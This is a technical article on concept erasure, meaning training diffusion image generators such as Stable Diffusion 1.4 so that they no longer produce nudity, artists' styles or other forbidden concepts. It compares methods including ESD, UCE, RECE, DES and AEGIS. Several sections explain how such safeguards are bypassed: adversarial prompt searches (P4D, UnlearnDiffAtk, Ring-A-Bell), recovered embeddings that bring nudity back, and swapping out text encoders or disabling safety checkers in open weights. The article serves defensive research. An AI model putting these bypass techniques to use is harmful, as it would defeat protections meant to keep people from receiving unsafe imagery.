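# Training image generators to refuse unsafe content whatever the prompt says

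## How image generators work and where a refusal can sit

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description. Many of the best-known ones, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the openly released Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little at a time until a picture is left. Developers train them on huge collections of captioned images from the web. Those collections include pornography, violence and the faces of real people, so the models can draw these things too.

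Concept erasure is an attempt to remove a trained model's ability to draw something by changing its weights (the numbers set in training). The "concept" may be nudity, violence, a painter's style or one celebrity's face, and the model should still draw everything else as before. Early methods changed how the model responds to particular words, so other wordings could still produce the concept. Later methods train on the unsafe images themselves, in the hope that the refusal will hold whatever the prompt says. Whether it can hold depends on how the model turns noise and words into a picture.

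### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Working on full-size images is slow, so they first train an encoder, which compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers (the latent), and a decoder, which turns a latent back into an image. According to the copy of the developers' notes on GitLink, the first version of Stable Diffusion shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid, where all the diffusion happens.

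To train the model, developers take the latent $z$ of a training image, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mix the two:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The step number $t$ sets the proportions of picture and noise. Usually $\alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$, so as $t$ rises the picture fades and the noise grows. A neural network called a U-Net receives the mixture, the step number and the caption $c$, and outputs a guess $\hat\epsilon$ at the noise. Training reduces the squared error $\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon\|^2$ over a very large number of examples. Nobody labels anything as a boat or a naked body. The network's guesses become good only once its weights hold a lot of information about what pictures look like.

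A guess at the noise is also a guess at the picture. Solving the mixing formula for $z$ gives the clean-image estimate (strictly, an estimate of the clean latent):

$$\hat z = \frac{z_t - \sigma_t \hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

Substituting the definition of $z_t$ shows the error in this estimate: $\hat z = z + \frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon)$. The ratio $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$ is large when the mixture is mostly noise, so small errors in the predicted noise become large errors in the picture. The estimate gets sharper as the noise decreases. Someone who wants the model to produce a different picture can set $\hat z$ to that picture, solve for $\hat\epsilon$, and train the model to output that noise prediction.

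Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the U-Net predicts the noise, and the sampler (the program that runs the steps) forms the clean-image estimate and moves to a slightly less noisy latent in line with it. Because there is no original picture to recover, these estimates determine what the final image shows. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, a recent method for image-based erasure, used fifty such steps for each test image. The decoder then converts the last latent into pixels.

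### The prompt and the empty prompt

A separate network, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

The sampler then exaggerates the effect of the prompt. The technique is classifier-free guidance, and it comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, who wanted a way to trade variety for image quality without a second network. During training they delete the caption at random from some of the examples. One network thus learns two predictions: a conditional one, with the prompt, and an unconditional one, with an empty prompt. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 the developers dropped 10% of the captions, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*. At each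 step of generation the sampler asks for both predictions and combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the conditional prediction, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ the unconditional one and $s$ the guidance scale. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeGen*, give 7.5 as the typical scale. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with $w = s - 1$, which causes some confusion when people compare settings.)

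At a guidance scale of 7.5, the formula becomes $\tilde\epsilon = 7.5\,\epsilon_c - 6.5\,\epsilon_\varnothing$. The empty-prompt prediction $\epsilon_\varnothing$ has nearly as much weight as the prompted prediction $\epsilon_c$, with the opposite sign, at every sampling step. The survey *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) points out that the empty-prompt term drops out only at a scale of exactly 1. Above 1, the sampler pushes the image away from what the model would have generated without a prompt.

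Suppose erasure training has moved the conditional prediction to a safe target $\epsilon^*$ but left the unconditional prediction $\epsilon_\varnothing$ unchanged. The sampler then uses $\epsilon^* + 6.5\,(\epsilon^* - \epsilon_\varnothing)$, which overshoots the target by 6.5 times the gap between the two predictions. If both predictions equal $\epsilon^*$, the gap is zero and the sampler follows the target exactly at any guidance scale.

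The unconditional prediction can generate images on its own. When the prompt is empty, the conditional and unconditional predictions are the same, so guidance has no effect, but the model still generates an image. Xiang and colleagues train the empty-prompt prediction because supervision under a prompt does not explicitly constrain what the model can do without one.

### Where the words enter

Inside the U-Net, the prompt reaches the image through cross-attention layers. Each position on the latent grid yields a vector called a query, and each token of the prompt yields a key and a value. With these vectors stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer computes

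$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The product $QK^\top$ scores every position against every token, the softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output at that position is the corresponding blend of the token values. With the prompt "a red boat on a lake", the positions where the hull is forming would typically put much of their weight on "boat".

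Self-attention layers do the same arithmetic with queries, keys and values that all come from the image. They let the model keep distant parts of a picture consistent, so that both arms belong to one body and the shadows fall in the same direction.

Xiang and colleagues count 859.3 million linear and convolutional weights in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4, of which 49.6 million belong to self-attention and 44.0 million to cross-attention. The matrices that turn text embeddings into keys and values contain 19.2 million, a little over 2% of the total. A method that edits only those matrices can change how a word affects the image while leaving the rest of the U-Net unchanged.

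Li and colleagues built SafeGen on this distinction. It retrains only the self-attention layers, which they call "vision-only" because these layers take no text as input. The term is accurate for the layers' weights but slightly overstated for the features that pass through them. Self-attention and cross-attention layers alternate in the U-Net, so an image feature that has passed through one cross-attention layer already carries some of the prompt.

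### What a refusal looks like

An image generator cannot decline a request in words, as a chat system can, because every run produces an image. To refuse, it has to produce something other than what was requested, and whoever trains the model must either choose what that will be or accept whatever the model produces.

The mildest outcome keeps the scene and changes only the forbidden part. When Xiang and colleagues erased nudity, their model often drew clothing over the areas that had been bare. In other cases the model itself produced a local blur or a texture like a censor's patch. SafeGen aims for blurring by training on unsafe images paired with blurred versions of them. For other concepts, the natural substitute may be a stranger's face in place of a celebrity's, or a realistic rendering of a scene that the user wanted in the style of Van Gogh. A model may also draw an unrelated scene.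 If the training has done enough damage, the output is too ruined to show anything recognisable, including unsafe content.

A test that checks only for forbidden content counts all of these outcomes as successes, but they differ a great deal for users. Someone whose innocent prompt happens to touch on the erased concept can probably use a picture of a clothed figure but has little use for a blur. But the clothed figure hides the refusal, while the blur makes it obvious.

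The count of unsafe images depends on the detector, since a blurred image can pass as a refusal under one and be flagged as a failure under another. Xiang and colleagues noticed that NudeNet, a common nudity detector, frequently flagged censored or non-explicit pictures as nude. They replaced it with a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text as input) that decides whether explicit nudity is recognisable.

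### Keeping score on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to obtain forbidden content that succeed, usually as counted by a judge model, so lower is safer. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how much a batch of generated images differs from a batch of real ones, based on features that an image-recognition network extracts from both, and lower is better. CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its prompt by comparing CLIP's embeddings of the two, and higher is better. A model that produced only unrecognizable images would have an attack success rate of zero but would score poorly on the other two measures.

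Most experiments in this field use Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Stability AI released to the public on 22 August 2022. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) highlighted that, unlike with DALL-E, the company had released the whole model, and anyone with a good enough graphics card could run it at home. Researchers could therefore change its weights, and once they had reported results for early erasure methods on it, they had a reason to test later methods on it too. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) say in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* that they used version 1.4 to allow comparison with earlier work. Xiang and colleagues were still using it in October 2026.

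Stable Diffusion 1.4 is now four years old, so a good result on it is decent evidence that a training method can work but rather weaker evidence about any generator that a company sells today. Some newer work tests on other models. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) uses Flux.1-dev, a flow-matching model, which predicts a direction from noise to image, whereas Stable Diffusion predicts the noise.

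Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, even when the papers use the same model. For the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, Xiang and colleagues report an FID of 14.0 and a CLIP score of 26.6, while *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), a paper on safeguards that act during sampling, reports 25.04 and 31.38. Both used captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The choice of reference images, the version of CLIP and the number of generated images all affect these scores. Xiang and colleagues generated 30,000 images for each model, while *Differential Vector Erasure* used 480 for each artist's style.

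Attack success rates also need a baseline, because even an unmodified model does not produce unsafe images every time it is asked. In Xiang and colleagues' nudity tests, the original model produced explicit images for 35.6% of ordinary requests and for between 3.5% and 70.5% of deliberate attempts, depending on the attack. A 5% success rate after erasure could therefore be a large improvement or no improvement.

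### Where safety can be added

Park and colleagues list four places for a safeguard: the training data, the model's weights, the sampling process and a check on the finished image. A fifth option is to filter the prompt.

The earliest safeguard is to remove unsafe images from the data before training, which leaves the model far less to learn them from. But developers who later change their minds about the data have to train the model again from scratch. Li and colleagues put the retraining of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on filtered data at up to 200,000 hours. That is almost 23 years, so the figure must be total machine time across many processors. Park and colleagues call filtering at this scale infeasible, which seems too strong given that Stability AI did it.

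Concept erasure starts from a trained model's weights and needs little computing by comparison. Xiang and colleagues removed the Van Gogh style in 14.2 minutes on a single processor. The main worry is that erasure may also damage permitted images. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) raise the further objection that what people consider safe varies with culture and personal sensitivity, and retraining the model to suit each view takes data and computing power.

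Na and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and intervene during sampling. At each step, their method estimates the clean image, applies a safety classifier to that estimate, and shifts the prompt's embedding to raise the safety score. Safe Latent Diffusion, an older method, makes an extra noise prediction conditioned on a description of unsafe content and steers sampling away from that prediction. SAFREE filters the prompt's embeddings to move them away from unsafe meanings. These methods can do very well in tests. On Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to get around safeguards, *Decoupled Safety Control* reports an attack success rate of 79.7% for plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 27.8% for SAFREE. Adding the paper's own controller, which decides at each step how hard to intervene, lowers SAFREE's rate to 2.5%. In the same comparison, ESD and RECE, two erasure methods that change the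 weights, had rates of 45.6% and 17.7%.

Those figures apply when a company runs the model on its own machines and sends out only pictures. The comparison changes once users have the weights, because they then run the sampler on their own computers and can switch to the ordinary one, which works on the same weights.

Filters have the same weakness, since users can remove them in the code, as Li and colleagues note. Park and colleagues make the same point about any classifier that accompanies open weights. Stability AI shipped Stable Diffusion with a safety classifier switched on by default, but told users in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that they could readily adjust its settings. In the official repository, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the safety checker has its own folder next to the text encoder, the U-Net and the image encoder and decoder, and the U-Net generates images equally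 well without it.

That leaves data filtering and concept erasure, whose effects are in the weights and therefore in every copy of the file. These effects are not permanent, since anyone with the file can train the model further. When version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion lost the ability to make explicit images, Artnet News expected third-party releases to restore it quickly. A user with the weights can also bypass the text encoder and supply embeddings that match no word, or supply no prompt and start from something other than pure noise. An erased model has to withstand all of this if its developers plan to publish it, but mostly just typed prompts if it runs behind a company's website.

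## Training the model not to respond to unsafe words

Most people prompt image generators with text, so the first concept-erasure methods worked on the words. This approach, called prompt-based erasure, trains the model to stop connecting a word like "nudity" with naked bodies. A request for nudity should then produce something else. Developers don't need to collect unsafe images for this, because what the model learned about the word in its original training is enough to steer it away.

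### Steering away from a word

A large share of later work builds on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). Its inventors, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, make two copies of Stable Diffusion, freeze one and train the other. At each training step, the copy in training starts from noise and, with the prompt "nudity", denoises as far as a randomly chosen step $t$. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in this half-finished latent twice, once with the word ($\epsilon_c$) and once with an empty prompt ($\epsilon_\varnothing$). The difference between the two predictions is what the word contributes, and ESD reverses it to get a target:

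$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

$\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Training reduces the squared error between $\epsilon^*$ and the noise the trained copy predicts for "nudity". The original experiments trained for 1,000 steps, using one latent per step.

The target is the guidance formula with a guidance scale of $-\eta$. It comes from asking for a model in which images that fit the concept $c$ are less probable than before:

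$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

By Bayes' rule, $P(c\,|\,x)$ is proportional to $P(x\,|\,c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives $\nabla\log P(x) - \eta\,(\nabla\log P(x\,|\,c) - \nabla\log P(x))$. A diffusion model's predicted noise is, up to a scaling factor, the negative of such a gradient, so replacing each gradient with the matching noise prediction gives $\epsilon^*$. Gandikota and colleagues also decoded the difference $\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing$ into an image, amplified tenfold, and could see the concept's style or attributes in it.

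If training succeeds and leaves the unconditional prediction unchanged, the sampler at a guidance scale of 7.5 uses $\epsilon_\varnothing - 7.5\,\eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$. With $\eta = 1$, it pushes away from nudity exactly as hard as the original model pushed towards it. The formula doesn't specify what the picture should show instead. According to *All but One* (2023), ESD tends to replace the erased concept with completely unrelated ones. A follow-up method, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion, trains the model to match the unconditional prediction, which is roughly ESD with $\eta$ set to zero.

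The choice of which weights to train matters as much as the choice of target. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the U-Net, while ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-x, his style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles barely changed. ESD-u also removed traces of his style from images in the styles of many other artists. They therefore recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity, which a model can draw even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

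They tested ESD-u on I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts, many of which contain no explicit term. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts and the erased model produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI had trained on filtered data, produced 417. A larger $\eta$ removes more, at a price:

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
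|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

ESD-u only partly erased some concepts. After training to erase "church", an image classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the model's images, down from 73.8%. The training often removed the crosses but left the buildings.

*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) points out that ESD's loss is still the main erasure term in many methods, but the loss may suit newer generators less well. Models such as FLUX Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo generate an image in a few steps because their developers trained them to reproduce the guided output directly. Their conditional prediction already includes the guidance, so subtracting the unconditional prediction may no longer isolate the concept. This is a hypothesis, but it is worrying because ESD's only training signal is that subtraction.

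### Solving for the new weights

ESD gets to its new weights by trial and correction. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate them directly. Their method, UCE, edits only the matrices that turn text embeddings into keys and values. These matrices are linear, so the developer can write down what each one should do and solve for it. If $W_{\text{old}}$ is one of the original matrices, the edited matrix $W$ minimises

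$$\sum_{i}\|W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j}\|W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\|^2$$

The first sum, over the concepts to erase, makes the embedding $c_i$ of an unwanted word act like the embedding $c_i^*$ of a harmless one, such as "art" for an artist's name or the empty prompt for "nudity". The second sum covers concepts to preserve, whose keys and values should stay the same. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the edit takes less than a minute.

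Because everything is linear, it's possible to see what the edit does to words that nobody listed. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the problem with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on the preserved concepts and on the overall size of the change. For a single erased concept $c$, their solution rearranges to this effect on any other embedding $d$:

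$$W d = W_{\text{old}}\,d + (c^\top M^{-1} d)\; W_{\text{old}}\,(c^* - c)$$

where $M = cc^\top + \lambda_1\sum_j c_j c_j^\top + \lambda_2 I$. The number $c^\top M^{-1} d$ measures how far $d$ overlaps with $c$, after a discount for the preserved concepts. For the erased word itself it is close to 1 when the penalties are small, and the word behaves like its replacement. For an embedding with no overlap it is 0 and the edit does nothing. A synonym gets only as much of the erasure as its embedding shares with the listed word.

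In Gandikota and colleagues' comparison on I2P, UCE removed 49% of the nudity and ESD-u removed 64%. The same ESD variant had removed 83% on the same prompts in its own paper, which shared three of the same researchers, so the result evidently depends a great deal on the way of counting. UCE changed the images for ordinary captions much less. Its images differed from the original model's by 0.12 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, and ESD-u's differed by 0.23. UCE was also better both at erasing whole objects and at preserving the others. A classifier recognised the erased object in an average of 2.6% of UCE's images and 12.6% of ESD-u's, and accuracy on the other objects was 79.8% for UCE and 63.2% for ESD-u.

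Gong and colleagues soon found the gap that the linear formula predicts. When they gave an edited model the prompt "nudity", it drew landscapes and other unrelated pictures. They then calculated the embedding for which the edited matrices produced the closest output to what the original matrices had produced for "nudity". Given that embedding, the model drew nude images again. Their method, RECE, erases the new embedding too, then calculates the next one, and runs three rounds of this for nudity. The whole process takes three seconds.

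Without a limit, those repeated edits degrade unrelated images. An embedding of zero would change nothing, so Gong and colleagues add a penalty that keeps each new embedding small. On I2P, NudeNet detected 646 nude body parts in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. RECE's images differed a little more from the original model's, with an FID of 2.82 compared with 1.82 for UCE.

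### Changing the text encoder

A developer can put the refusal in the text encoder, which comes before the U-Net. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, NeurIPS 2025) presents one such method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES). Ahn and Jung chose the encoder because earlier research found that knowledge of a concept is scattered across many layers of the U-Net but fairly concentrated in the encoder.

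They start from 6,911 pairs of unsafe and safe prompts. For each unsafe prompt, they look through all the safe prompts for the one whose embedding $s^*$ is least similar. Even these turned out to point slightly in the direction of nudity, so they subtract that direction and use the result as the target:

$$t = s^* - \lambda\,\frac{n}{\|n\|}$$

where $n$ is the original embedding of "nudity" and $\lambda$ a scaling factor. Training then combines three losses. One turns the embedding of each unsafe prompt towards its target $t$. Another holds the embeddings of safe prompts in place, with most force on those least related to nudity. The last makes "nudity" itself equivalent to an empty prompt, so that an attacker who extracts its embedding gets nothing useful.

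Training takes 90 seconds and generation is no slower afterwards. Ahn and Jung report an attack success rate of 0.52% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 9.47% on the newer FLUX.1. On I2P prompts, the count of nude body parts fell from 851 to 16, compared with 105 for ESD and 216 for UCE. FID improved slightly, from 16.57 to 15.44, but the CLIP score dropped from 26.46 to 25.52, meaning the images matched their prompts slightly less well.

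These figures are among the best for any method of this kind, and DES may be very useful on a company's own server. It is less useful in a published model because it leaves the U-Net unchanged, so anyone with the files can restore the original model by putting back the original text encoder.

### Why a list of words is never complete

Later experiments contradict Gandikota and colleagues' belief that users could not get round ESD even with access to the weights, and users need no special skill to trigger some of the failures. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used ESD to erase "nudity". Starting from pure noise, they compared the noise that the model predicted before and after the erasure for "nudity" and four related words ("naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure"). The predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked" but little for the other three words. In the unmodified model,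 "nudity" and "naked" had also been close together, with the other three further away.

Other researchers report the same weakness. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for removing the named concept without regard to related ones. *Receler* (2023) found that models still drew an object erased with ESD or UCE when the prompt described it without naming it, and the pictures looked much like the original model's.

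Words other than synonyms can also have this effect, since any word that often appeared in the captions of explicit training images could have become associated with them. The name of a performer who mostly appears nude in photographs would presumably lead the model to generate nudity, and the name of a painter of nudes might too. One of the prompts Li and colleagues use to illustrate their nudity tests contains an actor's name and a description of an underwear advertisement, but no word for nudity.

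Strings that mean nothing to a human reader can also make an erased model behave as the original did, because the text encoder converts any sequence of tokens into embeddings. The encoder has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and a prompt can contain dozens of them. Attack programs search this space automatically for a sequence that works. One such program, UnlearnDiffAtk, uses the model's internals in its search. In Li and colleagues' tests on a model with nudity erased by ESD, 20.42% of the benchmark's original prompts produced nudity, and 76.05% did after UnlearnDiffAtk modified them.

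A developer could erase a longer list of words, but erasing many words eventually harms the whole model. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 artists, image quality held up. At 500 artists, the CLIP score fell from 31.32 to 21.06 and FID rose from 14.49 to 72.40. The damage might well be smaller for 500 synonyms for nudity, because they would overlap more than 500 painters do. But the list still wouldn't include the meaningless strings.

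All of these failures occur because the model can still generate the image. UCE and RECE edit only a small part of the U-Net's weights, and DES edits none of them. The remaining weights can still turn noise into a naked body, given keys and values close to those that "nudity" used to produce. Erasure blocks the known inputs that lead to such an image, but there are too many others to list. ESD-u is a partial exception because it changes the layers that draw the image. However, its training corrects only what the model predicts for one word, and any effect on other prompts is a by-product.

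### Training against hard prompts

When nobody can list the dangerous prompts in advance, a program can search for them during training. AdvUnlearn (2024) repeatedly finds a prompt that makes the current model produce the erased concept, then applies the ESD loss to that prompt instead of the original word. A retention loss penalises any change in the model's predictions for a set of permitted prompts. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), AdvUnlearn's developers tried the procedure on different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found it most robust when applied to the text encoder. Receler also applies the ESD loss to learned prompts, and adds a term to confine the changes to the part of the image where the concept appears. STEREO first collects hard prompts, then uses them to erase the concept.

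AEGIS goes one step further and changes the target as well. In ESD, the target points away from the chosen word. Li and colleagues argue that "nudity" is a poor choice, because it lies some way from the centre of the cluster formed by all the words with similar meanings. They replace it in the target with an embedding $c'$ that corresponds to no particular word:

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon_{c'} - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

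At every training step, AEGIS adjusts $c'$ slightly to keep the frozen model's prediction for it close to both the frozen model's prediction and the trained model's current prediction for "nudity". This is meant to bring $c'$ near the centre of the cluster, so that moving away from it moves the whole cluster. At the same time, AEGIS keeps searching for hard prompts and trains on them, as AdvUnlearn does.

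Li and colleagues then attacked models from which each method had erased nudity. The P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk attacks use access to a model's internals to tailor their prompts, while Ring-A-Bell doesn't need that access. The table also includes SalUn, a method that erases a concept by reassigning it to other concepts at random.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score (×100) |
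|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 100% | 83.10% | 16.70 | 31.1 |
| UCE | 93.62% | 79.58% | 33.10% | 17.10 | 30.9 |
| RECE | 87.32% | 72.54% | 13.38% | 17.61 | 29.4 |
| ESD | 87.94% | 73.24% | 69.72% | 18.18 | 30.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 80.14% | 64.79% | 59.86% | 19.34 | 29.0 |
| STEREO | 45.77% | 14.08% | 7.04% | 18.27 | 28.6 |
| SalUn | 19.86% | 11.27% | 7.04% | 33.62 | 28.7 |
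| AEGIS | 12.06% | 8.45% | 3.52% | 17.43 | 30.3 |

All the figures come from the team that built AEGIS, and the comparison puts AdvUnlearn at somewhat of a disadvantage. To treat the methods equally, Li and colleagues applied them all to the U-Net, but AdvUnlearn works best in the text encoder. Ahn and Jung tested it there and counted only 27 nude body parts on I2P, close to the 16 for their own method, though I2P is a much milder test than an attack tailored to the model. ESD's rate under UnlearnDiffAtk is 73.24% in this table and 76.05% in another in the same paper, so differences of a few points probably mean little, but the gap between AEGIS and ESD is far larger.

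The new target also helps when nothing else changes. Using $c'$ in plain ESD lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against it from 76.05% to 26.06%, and using it in AdvUnlearn lowered the rate from 64.79% to 5.63%. Li and colleagues describe their account of the cluster as a guess, and these results don't prove it, but they suggest that the choice of target had limited earlier methods.

The same account could explain why robust erasure so often spoils permitted images. If training pushes the model away from a word near the edge of the cluster, it affects the rest of the cluster only when it changes the weights a great deal. A change that large also disturbs concepts unrelated to nudity. SalUn seems to be an example, because its attack success rates are among the lowest in the table but its FID is twice the original model's.

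A retention loss is the usual remedy, but it can work against the erasure. In Li and colleagues' runs, the gradients of the two losses pointed in opposing directions through much of the training. They also distrust retention sets, since a small collection of permitted prompts can't represent everything the model can draw and may even teach it the erased concept again. AEGIS instead penalises the distance between the current weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_0$, and handles the conflict explicitly. With $g_e$ as the erasure gradient and $g_r = \theta - \theta_0$, the update follows

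$$\hat g = g_e - \omega\,\frac{\langle g_e, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

whenever $\langle g_e, g_r\rangle$ is negative, which means that the next erasure step would take the weights further from where they began. At $\omega = 1$ the correction removes exactly this outward part of the step. The weights can still move sideways, at about the same distance from the original. When the two gradients don't conflict, AEGIS uses $g_e$ alone. It starts with $\omega$ at 0, so that the early steps erase freely, and raises it as training goes on.

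Without this correction, the attack success rate under UnlearnDiffAtk rose from 8.45% to 26.24% and FID worsened from 17.43 to 19.84, so the correction improved both robustness and image quality. Some trade-off between them remains, since holding $\omega$ at 1 from the start gave a marginally better FID (17.31) but a higher attack success rate (14.08%).

AEGIS is also less effective on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder. P4D succeeded against it in 35.92% of attempts there, and UnlearnDiffAtk in 26.76%. Li and colleagues suspect that concepts are more entangled in that model. Training on hard prompts also doesn't directly constrain what the model draws without a prompt.

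### Two meanings of "text-agnostic"

Researchers call safeguards of quite different designs "text-agnostic", a term that should mean the prompt makes no difference. Ahn and Jung apply it to SafeGen, which trains on images alone, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, apply it to a method that begins by reading the prompt.

Disciplined Diffusion computes the prompt's CLIP embedding and passes it through a small network trained on prompts labelled malicious or benign. It then compares the result with stored embeddings of harmful and harmless prompts. If the prompt resembles the harmful group, a second component finds the part of the image most closely related to the harmful concept and edits only that part. The user gets the edited image with no refusal message. Zhang and colleagues think this makes the filter harder to probe, because attackers rely on knowing which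 attempts it blocked.

Disciplined Diffusion seems to use "text-agnostic" to mean that the comparison doesn't depend on particular keywords, and in that sense the claim is fair. A disguised prompt may avoid every word on a blocklist and still have an embedding close to the harmful group. But the decision depends only on the prompt's embedding, so an empty prompt gets the same decision whether the starting image is unsafe or harmless. The method also leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so it is a filter combined with an image editor, and is as easy to remove as other filters.

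### Where working on words is enough

The first advantage of prompt-based erasure is that nobody has to collect unsafe images. Collecting explicit or violent images is unpleasant, and some kinds of unsafe images are illegal to possess. ESD needs only a word, because the model generates the partly denoised latents it trains on. DES needs only pairs of prompts.

Editing the model can also be very fast. UCE takes under a minute and RECE takes three seconds, so a developer can try several versions of an edit in an afternoon. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works on any generator whose cross-attention uses linear matrices for keys and values.

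The method's narrowness can also be useful. People who want a picture in the style of a living artist nearly always type the artist's name, so a refusal tied to the name covers most requests without affecting other artists' styles. To test ESD-x, Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that an image was by the same artist as five genuine works. Imitations from the unmodified model scored 3.21 on average, and images from the models trained with ESD-x scored 1.12. An attacker can still bring a style back. In the AEGIS tests, P4D recovered Van Gogh's style from an ESD model in 62% of attempts. But few customers of an image service run optimisation programs on their prompts, so this training is probably enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers and wants to honour an artist's request not to be imitated.

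## Preparing pairs of unsafe and safe images

Image-based erasure trains on pictures of the forbidden content, but a picture doesn't isolate that content the way a word like "nudity" does. A photograph of a nude woman in a forest contains nudity, a woman, trees and the general look of a photograph, and nothing in it marks which of these the developer objects to. Park and colleagues use this example to argue that a model trained only to move away from such a picture would also get worse at drawing women and forests.

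Their remedy is to add a second picture, the safe counterpart, which shows the same woman in the same forest with clothes on. The model should keep what the two pictures share and lose what appears only in the unsafe one. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal counterpart as a minimal change to the unsafe image that keeps the scene and removes or neutralises only the target attribute. Matched photographs like that are very hard to find, so developers make them.

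### Ways to make a counterpart

The simplest edit is to censor the image. For SafeGen, Li and colleagues took nude images from an existing collection and ran them through a neural network that finds naked areas and covers them with a thick mosaic. To each original and its censored version, they added an unrelated everyday photograph of people, picked at random from a different dataset, to preserve the model's ability to draw people in general. They used 100 of these triplets. No triplet shows the nude scene with the people clothed, so SafeGen learns to produce the mosaic.

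Park and colleagues wanted safe counterparts that look like ordinary pictures. They found that running the generator again with "dressed" in place of "naked" often changed unrelated parts of the image too. A different word changes the noise prediction at every step, including the earliest ones, when the latent is nearly all noise and the layout is not yet settled. A small difference at that stage can grow into a different pose or background, which may explain the unrelated changes.

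Their method, Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), therefore starts from the finished unsafe image and uses SDEdit, an existing editing technique. SDEdit adds noise to an image and then removes it under new guidance. Park and colleagues add noise up to three quarters of the way through the schedule. With Stable Diffusion 1.4's standard settings, this gives the picture a weight $\alpha_t$ of about 0.24 and the noise a weight $\sigma_t$ of about 0.97. Fine detail is lost at that level, but large shapes survive because the noise averages out over a wide area. The sampler then denoises towards "dressed" and away from "naked". In the usual implementation, the prediction for the unwanted word replaces the empty-prompt prediction in the guidance formula:

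$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{naked}} + 7.5\,(\epsilon_{\text{dressed}} - \epsilon_{\text{naked}})$$

There must be enough noise to remove all of the nudity, but not so much that the new picture has little in common with the old one. Even at a good setting, only the coarse features carry over, so a face or a small object may well change.

Xiang and colleagues avoid this compromise for nudity by editing only part of the image. In VisualErase, NudeNet locates the exposed areas, and these detections become a mask $\Omega$ that covers the area where clothes should go. An inpainting model, which fills in a chosen region of a picture, then paints opaque clothing that suits the scene. The final counterpart combines the edited image $\tilde x$ with the source image $x$:

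$$x_{\text{safe}} = \Omega \odot \tilde x + (1-\Omega)\odot x$$

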